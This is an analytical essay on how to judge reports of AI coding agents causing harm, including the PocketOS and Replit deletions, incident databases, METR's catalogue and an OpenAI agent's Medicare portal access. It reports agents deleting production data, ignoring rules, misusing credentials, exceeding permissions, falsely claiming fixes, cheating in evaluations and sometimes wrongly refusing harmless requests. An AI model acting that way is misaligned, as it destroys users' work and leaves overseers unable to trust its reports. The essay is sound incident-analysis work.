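Afterwards, Crane asked the agent to explain the deletion. It replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, hadn't checked, and had "violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent admitting its failures "on the record", and some of the coverage does too. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, a security vendor's chief executive cites the reply as evidence that the agent bypassed explicit rules. Tom's Hardware's first report concludes that the agent "knew"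 it was in the wrong.

The reply doesn't establish any of this. A language model generates text that fits the conversation so far, which by then presumably included the deletion, the rules and a user demanding an explanation. That is enough to produce a convincing confession, even if the reasons given had nothing to do with the action. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* makes a similar point and adds that agents can be sycophantic, meaning they tend to produce what will please the user.

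Anyone with the full transcript could test the confession by giving the transcript to a different model and asking the same question. If that model, which had deleted nothing, wrote much the same confession, the text would be a poor guide to what had happened inside the first model. Asking the original model repeatedly would be a weaker test. Different answers would show that its explanations were unreliable, but consistent answers could still be wrong.

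In its confession, the agent also overstated how clearly it had broken the rules. The one system rule it quoted at length forbids destructive Git commands unless the user requests them. Deleting a Railway volume isn't a Git command, so the agent broke that rule only if one reads it as covering destructive actions in general. If the agent did assume that the deletion would affect only staging, it misjudged the scope, much as GPT-5.6 did when it deleted users' home directories. Someone classifying the incident could cite the same reply as evidence of a mistaken belief or of disregard for rules.

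The agent's reply is still useful as a list of things to check. Crane says the rules it mentions are consistent with Cursor's published instructions and his own project's rules. Railway's records could show whether staging and production shared a volume. Anything the agent wrote before the deletion would be better evidence of its reasons than a confession written afterwards, because only the earlier text could have influenced what it did next.

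An agent's factual claims after an accident need checking too. In July 2025, an agent made by the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. The agent told him that the database could not be restored, but he tried anyway and recovered the data in minutes.

### How other cases compare

The table grades five cases by what someone other than the main accuser confirmed.

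| Case | The loss or outage | The agent's role |
|---|---|---|
| Replit and SaaStr, July 2025 | Replit confirmed it | Replit confirmed it |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Railway confirmed it | Railway confirmed the request, but only Crane describes the session |
| 48,000 project files, September 2026 | One user's account | One user's account |
| *The Challenge Sverige*, October 2026 | The broadcaster confirmed it | Anonymous sources allege it, and the broadcaster denies it |
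| Amazon, March 2026 | The outages were public | Disputed |

The Replit case is the best confirmed because the chief executive of the company that made the agent, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged that the agent had deleted production data and called this unacceptable. Lemkin had declared a code freeze, during which nothing was supposed to change, and said the agent ignored it. After the incident, Replit began automatically separating development databases from production ones. As with Railway, the fix is evidence that this safeguard had been missing.

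The report of 48,218 lost project files is much more detailed, but it rests on a Reddit post that its author later deleted. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, a developer told Claude Code to repair some software using copies and leave the original files alone. One job was to rebuild a test copy containing 614 junctions, which are Windows folders that point to another location. A cleanup script followed junctions into the live project and deleted what it found there. It removed about 55,550 files in all, including the stored contents and history that Git would have needed to restore them.

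A second article, TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, adds that the agent had written the cleanup script itself, and that the script protected top-level junctions but not the ones nested below them. This error is believable and the numbers are consistent (55,550 minus 7,332 is 48,218), but a precise total isn't evidence that the event happened. It is also unclear what the 7,332 counts, because the first article describes roughly 7,300 files as meant to be deleted, while the second describes the 7,332 as files copied from an older version.

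The agent itself told the developer to stop and read because it had broken something. Unlike the PocketOS confession, this was a claim about the state of the disk, which the developer could check. By then, Claude Code's undo feature could not help. Türkiye Gazetesi's *Yapay zeka ajanı 48 bin dosyayı sildi* notes that, according to the product's documentation, the feature covers changes made with the agent's file-editing tools but not files deleted by shell commands.

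In the television case, by contrast, the loss is certain but the agent's involvement is not. Tom's Hardware, in *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, cites anonymous sources in the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet who said that the production company Mastiff had given an AI agent access to its server and that the agent had deleted the finished season of *The Challenge Sverige*. The raw footage survived, but the broadcaster, TV4, confirmed that the edit was gone and postponed the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

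TV4's explanation changed. As The Insider reports in *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*, the channel first described a technical failure and said it knew nothing about an AI agent. Its program director then said that an AI agent had not acted independently, and TV4 finally blamed "the human factor" at Mastiff, "not AI". Mastiff declined to comment. Digital Trends' *A TV show’s entire season was reportedly erased by an AI agent* says that the program director did not entirely rule out AI.

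Some of these statements could be reconciled if an employee gave an agent a badly worded instruction, since one person might blame the agent and another the employee. That is speculation, and TV4 rejects it in its latest statement. The case shouldn't count as a confirmed side effect unless Mastiff or someone else with access to the server's records provides more evidence.

The evidence from Amazon is weaker still. Fortune (2026) reported that the company held a "deep dive" meeting after a series of website outages, and placed this directly after a warning about mistakes in AI-generated code. The placement suggests a connection but doesn't show that AI-assisted changes caused any of the outages. Even if they did, an engineer may have reviewed and deployed the code. A dataset of agents' side effects would need to record who or what made each change.

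### What a single case can establish

One confirmed case is enough to refute a claim that something can't happen. PocketOS lost its production database even though it was using what Crane calls the industry's best model, with written safety rules. A leading model with clear rules is therefore not always sufficient protection.

A good report can also establish the order of events if it includes commands, timestamps and the state of the system before and after. Ideally, it would also include the full session and the permission setting. Tom's Hardware reports that a user who lost files to Google's Antigravity agent warned others against its "turbo mode". The warning points to the permission setting, which Crane's much longer post doesn't give, but it doesn't prove that another mode would have prevented the loss.

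Case reports are probably most useful for finding missing safeguards. The PocketOS evidence is especially good because Railway already delayed the same deletion by 48 hours when it was made through the dashboard. If the API had applied the same delay, Crane could almost certainly have restored the volume himself. The case for requiring someone to type "DELETE" is weaker because an agent can type it too. Crane asks for a confirmation that an agent can't complete, such as approval by text message.

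Sometimes the missing safeguard is clearer than the cause of the loss. TV4 and its critics disagree about who or what deleted the season, but neither disputes that the backup failed. The developer in the Reddit case admitted not using GitHub properly, and an up-to-date remote copy would have made the loss far less serious.

None of this shows how often such accidents happen, because a case report doesn't count the times agents ran without one. A security researcher told ITPro that many more are quietly happening inside companies. He may well be right, but we can't confirm it from the PocketOS case.

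Crane also lists earlier failures involving Cursor, including one in which an agent ran commands after the user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and says the pattern is clear. The list is evidence that his experience wasn't unique. But it covers only Cursor, so it can't show that Cursor is more dangerous than its competitors, and it can't show that the problem is getting worse. Vivid cases are also more likely to become public.

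The case also doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.6 is less safe than another model, because nobody gave a different model the same task, token and instructions. Counts of reports by model don't show this either, because they don't account for how much each model was used.

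## Collections of incidents

Researchers collect incident reports to look for patterns across cases. They have to decide where to search, which events to include, when two reports describe the same event, and who judges how serious each event was. These choices can change the totals as much as the agents' behavior does.

How a collection merges duplicate reports affects its incident count. The OECD's monitor has a single entry for the GPT-5.6 deletions, while the *LLM-integrated code assistants* page of the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, has one entry for an investor's home directory and another for an engineer's production database. Some entries cover an unknown number of events. OECD's *Autonomous AI Agents Cause Data Breaches and Accelerate Cyberattacks* (2026) combines breaches caused by agents with attacks by people using agents, and classifies the whole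 as an AI incident.

### Complaints on GitHub

Al Hasan and Biswas searched the public issue trackers of 13 coding models and tools, including Claude Code. They had considered 19 systems but left out six agent frameworks because the complaints there were mostly about the software around the model. Problems with the model are hard to separate from problems with that software, though. When they later examined 15 of their confirmed incidents, they attributed six to the surrounding software.

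Three language models voted on whether each issue described a safety failure. The filter favored precision over completeness, so it probably dropped some real accidents that users had described poorly. The human annotators then removed setup errors, feature requests and bugs with no effect beyond the code. They also removed issues that a project's maintainers had marked as duplicates, and issues that they themselves recognized as describing the same event. An issue that describes a whole day of failures still counts once. In one such issue, the agent edited a configuration file it had been told to leave alone, claimed to have undone the edit, and separately crashed the production system.

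The annotators could give such an issue several labels. The most common were:

- **Broken constraints or instructions:** 221 of the 547 incidents (40.4%)
- **Destructive operations:** 134 (24.5%)
- **Bypassed access limits:** 100 (18.3%)
- **Forgotten context**, such as a rule from earlier in the session: 89 (16.3%)
- **Unsupported claims** to have done something: 86 (15.7%)

Some of the 547 cases are not side effects, including 41 of insecure code and 12 in which the agent wrongly treated a harmless request as a policy violation.

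The annotators also graded severity from 1 to 5. They rated 150 incidents (27%) critical and 176 high, together nearly 60% of the total. Critical is supposed to mean immediate, irreversible harm, and the examples are the deletion of more than 3,000 lines of working code and the $2,400 cloud bill. In the shared session logs, the model rated only 11 of 1,372 damaging episodes (under 1%) as hard to reverse. The two scales differ, but much of the gap between the two percentages probably arises because people rarely file an issue about damage they can undo quickly.

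Al Hasan and Biswas are cautious about intent, at least in their methods. Users often leave the exact prompt out of a public issue, so they don't try to infer how the prompt led to the failure. Instead, they record visible signs of autonomy, such as whether the agent could write files or run commands. They say they use the labels "deception" and "fabrication" to describe what the agent wrote, without making any claim about what the model intended.

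The discussion of results doesn't stick to this. It describes agents manipulating the environment "to feign task completion" and lying to mask their failures. An issue can show that an agent reported a fix it hadn't made, but not that it was trying to hide anything. The paper also explains why agents failed by quoting their later admissions, including one agent's statement that it had tried to blame the user. That statement is no better evidence than the confession in the PocketOS case.

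### The AI Incident Database

The AI Incident Database covers all kinds of AI, from self-driving cars to biased algorithms. It defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm in which an AI system is implicated. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a separate category, "issues", for risks that have not yet led to an incident. For example, a coding agent's ability to delete files without asking would be an issue. If the agent then deleted someone's folder, that would be an incident.

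An entry records an alleged harm, not necessarily a confirmed one, and the editors include "reportedly" or "allegedly" in most titles of agent entries. Counting entries therefore doesn't show how many accidents have been confirmed.

For early entries in the AI Incident Database, contributors ran Google searches, read promising links from the first three pages of results, and left out anything hypothetical, academic or harmless, according to the database's account of its history. This method finds incidents that the press has covered. By 2024 the database had over 750 incidents with more than 3,000 reports attached (*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, 2024), and recent entries about agents are numbered above 1,800.

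The AI Incident Database calls its admission criteria adaptive because editors accept or reject reports under rules that they have kept extending as the collection has grown. The second version of its editorial guide tells editors to stop and check the detailed rules when an event may already have an entry or when people dispute who or what caused it. Extending the rules is sensible, but it means that editors in different years may have treated similar events differently.

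Only some of the agent entries concern side effects. On the AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page, the four incidents with the most reports are a state-linked espionage campaign (34 reports) and three cases in which Anthropic's models attacked real targets during security tests (16 each). The deletions have far fewer reports, with five for Replit, four for the investor's home directory, three for PocketOS, and one for a folder containing 15 years of family photos.

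These numbers are a weak measure of severity because they depend on how much the press wrote and how many articles the editors attached. For example, many more than three outlets covered PocketOS.

Searching by category can also miss relevant cases and return irrelevant ones. In September 2026, the page for coding assistants covered Replit, the two GPT-5.6 deletions, two other accidents with production systems and a ransomware operator who used Cursor. It omitted PocketOS, although that case also involved Cursor, which is a coding assistant. A researcher who searched only that category would have missed one of the best-documented cases of the year and would have had to remove the ransomware case by hand.

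### METR's catalogue and the penalty for disclosure

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much narrower, listing only cases in which an agent took steps that were clearly against the user's intention. It scores each case on how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task and how much it deceived anyone about doing so. An honest mistake, such as using the wrong file path, wouldn't qualify, however much damage it caused.

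As of June 2026 the catalogue had 44 incidents:

| Where METR found them | Incidents |
|---|---|
| METR's own evaluations | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards | 21 |
| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies, in confidence | 2 |

METR had an agent search public documents and included every individual incident described in enough detail, except for tests designed to provoke misbehavior. It believes that most of the resulting 24 cases happened during real use.

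Anthropic accounts for 21 of the 24 public cases and OpenAI for the other three. Google and Meta have none, although METR's *Progress Report* (2026) explains that METR's assessment covered their internal models too. Anthropic could have the most cases simply because it publishes more about its agents, even if all four companies' agents behave identically, so the counts don't show that its agents are the worst behaved. Ranking companies by this count would penalize disclosure, since a developer that published nothing would score zero, and it would give Anthropic a reason to write shorter system cards.

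Comparisons between models from one developer have the same problem. Thirteen of the 21 cases involve Claude Mythos Preview, seven involve Opus 4.7 and one involves Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview may have misbehaved more often, but Anthropic may also have watched it more closely or described more of its incidents.

The cases from METR's own evaluations don't allow a fair comparison between models, even though the same organization ran the tests. METR found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and, after a quick review, chose the 18 it considered most interesting. A fair comparison would need every case from the same tests on every model, along with the number of attempts.

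METR's severity scores reflect how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent, not how much damage the agent did. METR sorts each incident into one of four tiers on this basis, and Claude Opus 4.7 then scores the incidents within each tier, including seven that involve Claude Opus 4.7 itself. If the model is lenient or harsh about its own behavior, the order within a tier could change, but not which tier an incident is in.

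The main limitation, which METR acknowledges, is that it relies mostly on public reporting, so it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies kept to themselves or never noticed.

Uneven disclosure also affects the other collections. Al Hasan and Biswas attribute Claude Code's prominence in their data to its popularity and its busy public issue tracker. A search of GitHub won't find complaints that users post on Cursor's own forum or problems that employees report only to their IT department.

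A legal duty to report would reduce the bias if it applied equally to every developer. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, finds that China, the European Union, Brazil and Canada had enacted or proposed mandatory reporting, but without clear plans for collecting consistent data. It also warns that conflicting definitions of an incident make research hard to compare.

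### Cyera's cases without an attacker

The closest figure to a count of side effects comes from Cyera, a company that sells data security products. Its report, *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026), found 344 cases of damage relevant to businesses in 7,246 public records dated September 2023 to May 2026. Of the 344 cases, 188 involved direct harm to an organization without an outside attacker. The records came from the AI Incident Database, the OECD, safety research, the security press and online discussions of production failures. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and sorted them, and Cyera's researchers reviewed the results.

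The post's summary defines the 188 cases this way, but the post later describes them as the cases that directly involved corporate production environments. The two definitions cover different groups. An agent that wipes a developer's laptop harms the organization without affecting production, and an attacker can use an agent to damage a production system.

The categories don't show which definition Cyera used. They contain 59 cases of poor access control or bypassed safeguards, 22 of exposed data and 137 of "real-world damage". These add up to 218, which is 30 more than the 188 cases reported. Perhaps 30 cases fit two categories and were counted twice, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. They describe some examples but don't list all 188 cases, so outsiders can't recount them. By contrast, Al Hasan and Biswas have released their labeled incidents, and METR publishes its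 full list with scores.

Some of the examples are doubtful. In one, a customer service platform left records in a publicly accessible database, which sounds like a configuration error rather than something an agent did. The post also says PocketOS permanently lost some recent data, although Railway had restored that data a month before the post appeared. It attributes the leak of Claude Code's source code to an agent moving too fast, but another Cyera article calls the leak "a minor developer mistake".

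That other article, Eisner's *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), appeared twelve days later. Eisner reports that an AI system caused harm while trying to help in 219 of 500 randomly sampled cases (44%), whereas Halamish and Tokarev kept under 5% of their records. He doesn't say which records the sample came from, and Cyera may have already filtered them. The criteria were also looser in places. Eisner describes all 219 cases as having meaningful impact on security, but one of his examples is a laboratory test of OpenAI's o1 that, as he notes, caused no production breach.

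Cyera has a commercial interest in reporting large numbers. *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) presents Cyera's series as an account of the problem that the company's new product, Agent Guardian, is meant to solve. The cases may still be accurate, and several link to public complaints. But I wouldn't quote the figure of 188 as a measurement without seeing the list of cases.

### Patterns that recur

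Three of these counts sort cases into categories similar enough to compare, though the labels don't match exactly.

| | Al Hasan and Biswas (547 incidents) | Halamish and Tokarev (218 categorized) | Eisner (219 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion or destruction | 134 | 65 | 64 |
| Actions beyond the agent's permissions | 100 | 59 | 38, plus 36 escapes from restrictions |
| Exposed data or secrets | 44 | 22 | 52 |
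| False or misleading reports | 189 labels | 23 | 29 |
| Ignored instructions | 221 | No category | No category |

Deletion makes up 24% of the first collection, 30% of the second and 29% of the third. The similarity of these shares is less meaningful than it appears, because Halamish and Tokarev's share would be 35% if the correct total were 188 and 19% if it were 344. The two Cyera counts may also draw on many of the same records.

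Much of the apparent agreement between collections comes from shared sources. Cyera took records from the AI Incident Database and the OECD, which both rely heavily on the press. The Replit deletion appears in both the AI Incident Database and Eisner's article. The PocketOS incident appears in the AI Incident Database, the OECD's monitor, and Halamish and Tokarev's post, and all three entries rely largely on one founder's account.

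The GitHub issues are better evidence because users wrote them. Cyera also cites five Claude Code issues. Their issue numbers are higher than any that Al Hasan and Biswas cite, so they probably describe later accidents. In one, a user asked the agent to close a single cryptocurrency position, and it moved nearly the whole balance to another account. In another, the agent deleted much of a Windows drive while the user was away for about 40 minutes.

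Agents have also used credentials beyond their intended purpose. In the PocketOS incident, an agent used a token meant for managing domains to do something else. In one of the GitHub issues, a developer asked an agent to investigate an authorization error, and it took secrets from a local file and sent them in a request that an outside service logged. The two reports are independent, so the pattern is real, but nobody has counted it separately from other kinds of unauthorized access.

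Ignored instructions have the strongest independent support. They are the most common label in the GitHub issues, at 40.4%, and Tang and colleagues found violated constraints in 38.33% of the episodes they identified in shared logs. The two studies used different records and labeling methods, but both depend on developers objecting, and developers who have written down a rule can easily object when an agent breaks it. METR's catalogue can't add support because it includes only cases in which the agent acted against the user's intention.

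### What a share can mean

The share of incidents in each category describes the mix of cases in a collection and can show which failures deserve a test or a safeguard. For example, Al Hasan and Biswas found that 134 of the GitHub incidents involved destructive operations, as they define them, but none of the 185 research papers they reviewed covered such operations. This gap is a good reason to build benchmarks that check what an agent has deleted.

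A task type's share of incidents doesn't show how likely agents are to fail at it. Bug fixing and configuration account for over 65% of the GitHub incidents and documentation for 8.4%, a ratio of about eight to one. If developers gave agents eight times as much bug fixing and configuration as documentation, the failure rates would be about the same, and if they gave them twelve times as much, documentation would have the higher rate.

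Al Hasan and Biswas acknowledge that they can't estimate the risk of a task from these data. Yet one of their headline findings is that the risk of catastrophic failure "scales directly with environmental autonomy". They base this on the finding that 65.1% of bug-fixing failures and 68.4% of configuration failures were of high or critical severity, compared with under half of documentation failures. An agent with more access can plausibly do more damage, but these percentages cover only reported failures, and they compare kinds of task rather than levels of autonomy for the same task.

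### Why the counts rise

Halamish and Tokarev found only 27 cases from January to November 2025, followed by a sharp increase from December. They attribute it to businesses adopting coding agents. That is probably part of the explanation, but a count of reports depends on three things:

reports collected = sessions × harms per session × share of harms that reach the collection

Suppose that over a year the number of sessions grows sixfold, agents become half as likely to cause harm in each session, and greater press interest doubles the share of harms that reach the collection. The number of incidents added to the collection each year would rise sixfold, even though the risk of harm per session had halved.

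The GitHub study gives a reason to doubt the timing of Cyera's increase. Al Hasan and Biswas assigned 100 failure labels to incidents from July 2025 and 182 to those from August. Cyera's total should be lower, because an incident can have several labels and Cyera looked only for cases relevant to businesses. Still, 27 cases in eleven months seem very few given how common public complaints already were. Some of the jump in December may reflect a change in what Cyera's sources covered.

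The number of GitHub labels fluctuated, falling to 99 in October and returning to 179 in December. Labels for forgotten context, however, fell every month, from 22 in September to 16, 8, 7 and then 5 in January 2026. A general drop in complaints can't explain this, because the December total was close to its peak. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that models with longer context windows, which can take in more text at once, may have helped. They can't confirm it, since users don't consistently record which model they were using, and the numbers are small.

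Aviation provides an example of a more informative trend, with deaths per passenger mile falling 81-fold since 1970. The AI Incident Database cites this figure to explain why it collects incidents. For coding agents, the equivalent would be harms per million sessions or tool calls, counted under the same rules each year.

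## How much harm goes unrecorded

The share of harms that reach a collection depends on three separate chances: that somebody notices the harm, that somebody reports it, and that the collectors include the report. Written out in full, the number of records is:

records = sessions × harm rate × chance of notice × chance of report × chance of inclusion

The harm rate is the average number of side effects per session. Each chance is calculated only among harms that passed the previous step, so the chance of report is the share of noticed harms that someone reports.

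In this invented example, records double while the harm rate halves:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions | 10 million | 20 million |
| Harm rate | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 2,000 |
| Harms | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Chance of notice | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of report | 2% | 4% |
| Chance of inclusion | 50% | 50% |
| Records | 50 | 100 |

Even an analyst who knew the number of sessions would find five records per million sessions in both years and think nothing had changed. Only an analyst who also knew how reporting had changed could see that agents were doing half as much harm per session.

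Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) use a similar breakdown in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They argue that trends are more reliable than totals, because a bias that stays the same from year to year cancels out. They are right about a constant bias, but the chance that an incident is reported can easily change within a year.

They also suggest giving each estimate an uncertainty factor. A factor of three means that the true value is probably between a third of the estimate and three times it. If each of the three chances had a factor of three and the errors were independent, the estimated number of harms would have a factor of about seven. If the errors were all in the same direction, the estimate could be off by a factor of 27 either way. In that case the plausible range would be more than 700-fold, and Mengesha and colleagues advise giving no estimate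 when the range is more than a hundredfold.

### Harm that nobody notices

Users have the least reason to look for damage when the agent has done what they asked. Chen and colleagues built VERIHARM-BENCH to produce this situation. They started with 200 ordinary shell-scripting tasks. A model slightly reworded each task's instructions based on how an agent had handled the original, either leaving out a detail or giving the agent more discretion. The new instructions were not allowed to include harmful requests. The model also wrote the hidden test for harm.

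An agent then attempted the reworded task. Unless the agent both finished the task and caused the harm, the model revised the wording and tried again, up to five times. This produced 1,046 cases. Two models scored them for quality, and the team kept the best 150.

Chen and colleagues then ran four stronger agents that had not been used to build the benchmark. The agents caused harm in 60.7% of runs, and in 58.2% of runs they both caused harm and completed the task. The rate of runs with both outcomes ranged from 50.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 72.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. About 96% of the harmful runs therefore passed the task's own test, and a user who relied on that test would have had no warning of the harm in those runs.

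These figures come from an experiment, not field data, and the task selection inflates both the 58% and the 96%. Early in the search, a single rewording was enough for about a fifth of task-agent combinations, but even that isn't a field rate, because the models doing the rewording were trying to cause harm. No users took part, so the benchmark doesn't measure how likely users are to notice harm. It does show that a passing test is poor evidence that nothing else went wrong.

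Some harms in the benchmark would also stay hidden longer than others. About half of the tasks involved deleting or emptying files, which the owner would discover the next time they needed them. In 23% of the tasks, the agent loosened permissions. For example, one agent gave every user on the machine full rights to several files because the instructions said teammates should have "no access issues". The owner might never find out unless somebody misused those rights. Deletions make up about a quarter of the incidents in several collections, perhaps partly because people notice them.

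Users also have to connect the damage with the agent. *Pharmacovigilance in Israel* describes a case from 2011, when a manufacturer changed the formulation of a thyroid medicine. Health professionals saw patients with hormonal problems but didn't blame the medicine because they didn't know it had changed. Similarly, if an agent deletes another program's data folder and the program won't start days later, the developer may not know about the deletion and so may not blame the agent.

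Health professionals who have never reported an adverse drug reaction have often never noticed one. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland and Healthcare Professionals' Perspectives*, 43 of the 55 respondents who had never filed a report said they would have done so if they had recognized a suspected reaction. Urging them to report more would achieve little. If agent users are similar, listing every deleted or overwritten file at the end of each turn would probably add more to the record than a better complaint form.

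### Harm that nobody reports

Embarrassment is one reason users may not report a loss even when they notice it. People who publicly describe a deleted project often admit that they had switched off the permission prompts or had no backup. The developer who lost 48,000 files admitted to not using GitHub properly and later deleted the post, though the reason for deleting it is not publicly known.

Confidentiality probably matters more in companies. An employee can't publish a session that contains a client's code, and the employer may not want customers to hear about the accident. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' filings to the US securities regulator. When a filing doesn't mention the relevant risk, the comparison can't show whether the incident cost the company nothing or the company didn't disclose the cost.

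Reporting an accident to a vendor also takes time and won't bring the files back, so many users will reasonably expect nothing in return. Users who still need help have a strong reason to go public. Crane, for example, published his account of the PocketOS deletion while waiting for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. A user who restored everything from a backup has almost no reason to do the same.

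Many accidents could therefore go unreported because they are easy to recover from. "Critical" accidents make up a much larger share of the GitHub study than "hard to reverse" accidents do of the shared session logs. If the two labels meant the same thing, which they do only roughly, a hard-to-reverse accident would be more than 40 times as likely as a milder one to end up as a GitHub issue.

Studies of drug reactions offer some evidence on why people do or don't report harm. The Pharmaceutical Journal describes a review of 21 studies in which patients often didn't know they could report a reaction or found the system confusing. Those who did report often wanted to spare other patients the same experience. García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023), in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, set out to update a 2009 review that found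 a strong link between underreporting and professionals' knowledge and attitudes. Agent users face a more confusing choice than patients, since they can complain on an issue tracker, a vendor's forum, Reddit or X, and it isn't obvious who reads each one.

Reporting laws don't yet make up for this. According to Mengesha and colleagues, California's law and the New York law that takes effect in 2027 cover only a few AI developers. They apply to catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control, and they don't require the reports to be published. Neither law would probably require a report when one programmer loses a folder.

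### What the collections take in

Even when someone reports harm, it may not get into a collection, because many collections depend on the press, which prefers sudden disasters with a named victim. The press is more likely to cover an agent that deletes a company's database in nine seconds than one that leaves slightly wrong settings in a hundred projects, even if the second does more harm in total. Mengesha and colleagues say that databases built from news over-represent dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. *Whose Risks Count?* adds that they over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

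*The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed agent failures, acknowledges that its counts depend on who publishes, and that a single independent research site supplies the largest share of its records. It seldom includes cases where safeguards worked, because few people write about accidents that were prevented.

The registry also gives an event one record however many people it affected. Mengesha and colleagues instead estimate how many harms each database entry describes. For cases of chatbots encouraging or failing to discourage self-harm, they found two entries from 2024, describing two harms in total. For 2025 they found 12 entries, describing between 10,014 and 110,025 harms, because a few entries summarized many cases. The estimated number of harms rose at least 5,000-fold while the number of entries rose sixfold, but almost all of the increase in harms depends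 on how the researchers treated those few entries.

### Harm that reaches the record late

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into non-public files on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. No customer was using the agent. OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) states that this happened "during internal training and evaluation", and TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) describes it as part of an evaluation of the model's capabilities. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026), the model was experimental and lacked the full safeguards of public products, and its task was to research government spending on medicines for skin conditions.

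The case therefore doesn't belong in a count of side effects among users. But its delays are unusually easy to trace, because the Australian government released almost 100 pages of messages about it. The dates below come from the timeline in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and, for the announcement, from Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

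| Date in eastern Australia | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, 4–5 am | The agent gets into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the access | 54 |
| 10 September, 2:42 am | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September, 2:12 pm | Agency staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 88 |
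| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

TechRadar dates the access to 18 June and the discovery to 11 August, and counts 84 days until the notice. Time zones probably explain the differences, since it was still 18 June in the United States when the agent got in.

More than half of the 97 days passed before anyone noticed the Medicare access. OpenAI had records of the run, and the government operated the portal, but neither detected the access at the time. OpenAI found it only because an unrelated attack on Hugging Face in July prompted a search through what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". Without that attack, the access might never have been documented.

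OpenAI's description of the incident also changed. In an email on 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials. According to IT-Online, its public statement on 28 September included credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An incident record based on the email would have understated the severity.

Such delays make it look as though fewer incidents happened in recent months than actually did. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined 75 incidents with self-driving vehicles in the AI Incident Database and found an average reporting delay of 170 days. They correct for the delay with a method from epidemiology. For example, if half of a month's incidents usually appear within three months, an analyst can double the count for a month that ended three months ago.

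The correction fails when the delays change. A company that searches its old logs can add many events at once. OpenAI's review found activity on three other Australian government sites along with the Medicare portal. Abraham and colleagues also adjusted for exposure and media attention. They concluded that such models couldn't determine risk on their own and recommended that experts judge the results.

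### What drug safety has learned

Doctors and patients have voluntarily reported suspected side effects of medicines for decades, and researchers have repeatedly measured how many go unreported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. The studies looked for reactions intensively, for example by monitoring patients in a hospital, and then checked how many of those reactions had reached the ordinary reporting system. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not been reported there.

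At that rate, an analyst would multiply the number of reports by about 17 to estimate the number of reactions. But the rates in the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%, which give multipliers from about 6 to 50. No single multiplier works everywhere, even with a formal reporting system and careful studies.

The review only partly supports the idea that serious harm gets reported anyway. In the general-practice studies that made the comparison, doctors failed to report 95% of all reactions and 80% of the more serious ones. In the hospital studies, 95% of serious reactions still went unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* notes that only 4% of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national system. An Australian hospital reported 71.6% of severe skin reactions among 81 patients, so local routines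 seem to matter at least as much as severity.

Publicity can change the number of side-effect reports even when the drug stays the same. In 2017, New Zealand moved about 45,000 patients to a new generic version of the antidepressant venlafaxine. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, counted the reports that followed. Before any coverage, the national center received six reports a month. Newspaper stories in early 2018 raised this to about 26, and during four months of television coverage it averaged 79.

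The content of the reports changed too. Monthly reports of suicidal thoughts, which the broadcasts had mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24, while reports of dizziness, which they hadn't, rose from 0.2 to 7. MacKrill and colleagues attribute the increase to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects experience them or blame the drug for common symptoms. Some patients may also have been reporting real reactions they had previously kept to themselves, and we can't tell these explanations apart from the number of reports alone.

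A single news story can account for a large share of a country's adverse-effect reports. *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums* describes the French response to a new formula of the thyroid drug Levothyrox in 2017. Amid heavy media coverage, patients reported about 32,000 adverse effects, 42% of all those collected in France that year.

News of the PocketOS deletion may have had a similar effect on complaints about agents. A researcher could check whether GitHub issues about deleted data increased more in the weeks after Crane's post than issues about failures the coverage didn't mention, much as MacKrill and colleagues compared symptoms. A news story can prompt users to look for missing files, report old losses, or blame the agent for something they deleted themselves. A nocebo effect would explain little of any increase, because a news story can't make a file disappear.

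#### Where the comparison fails

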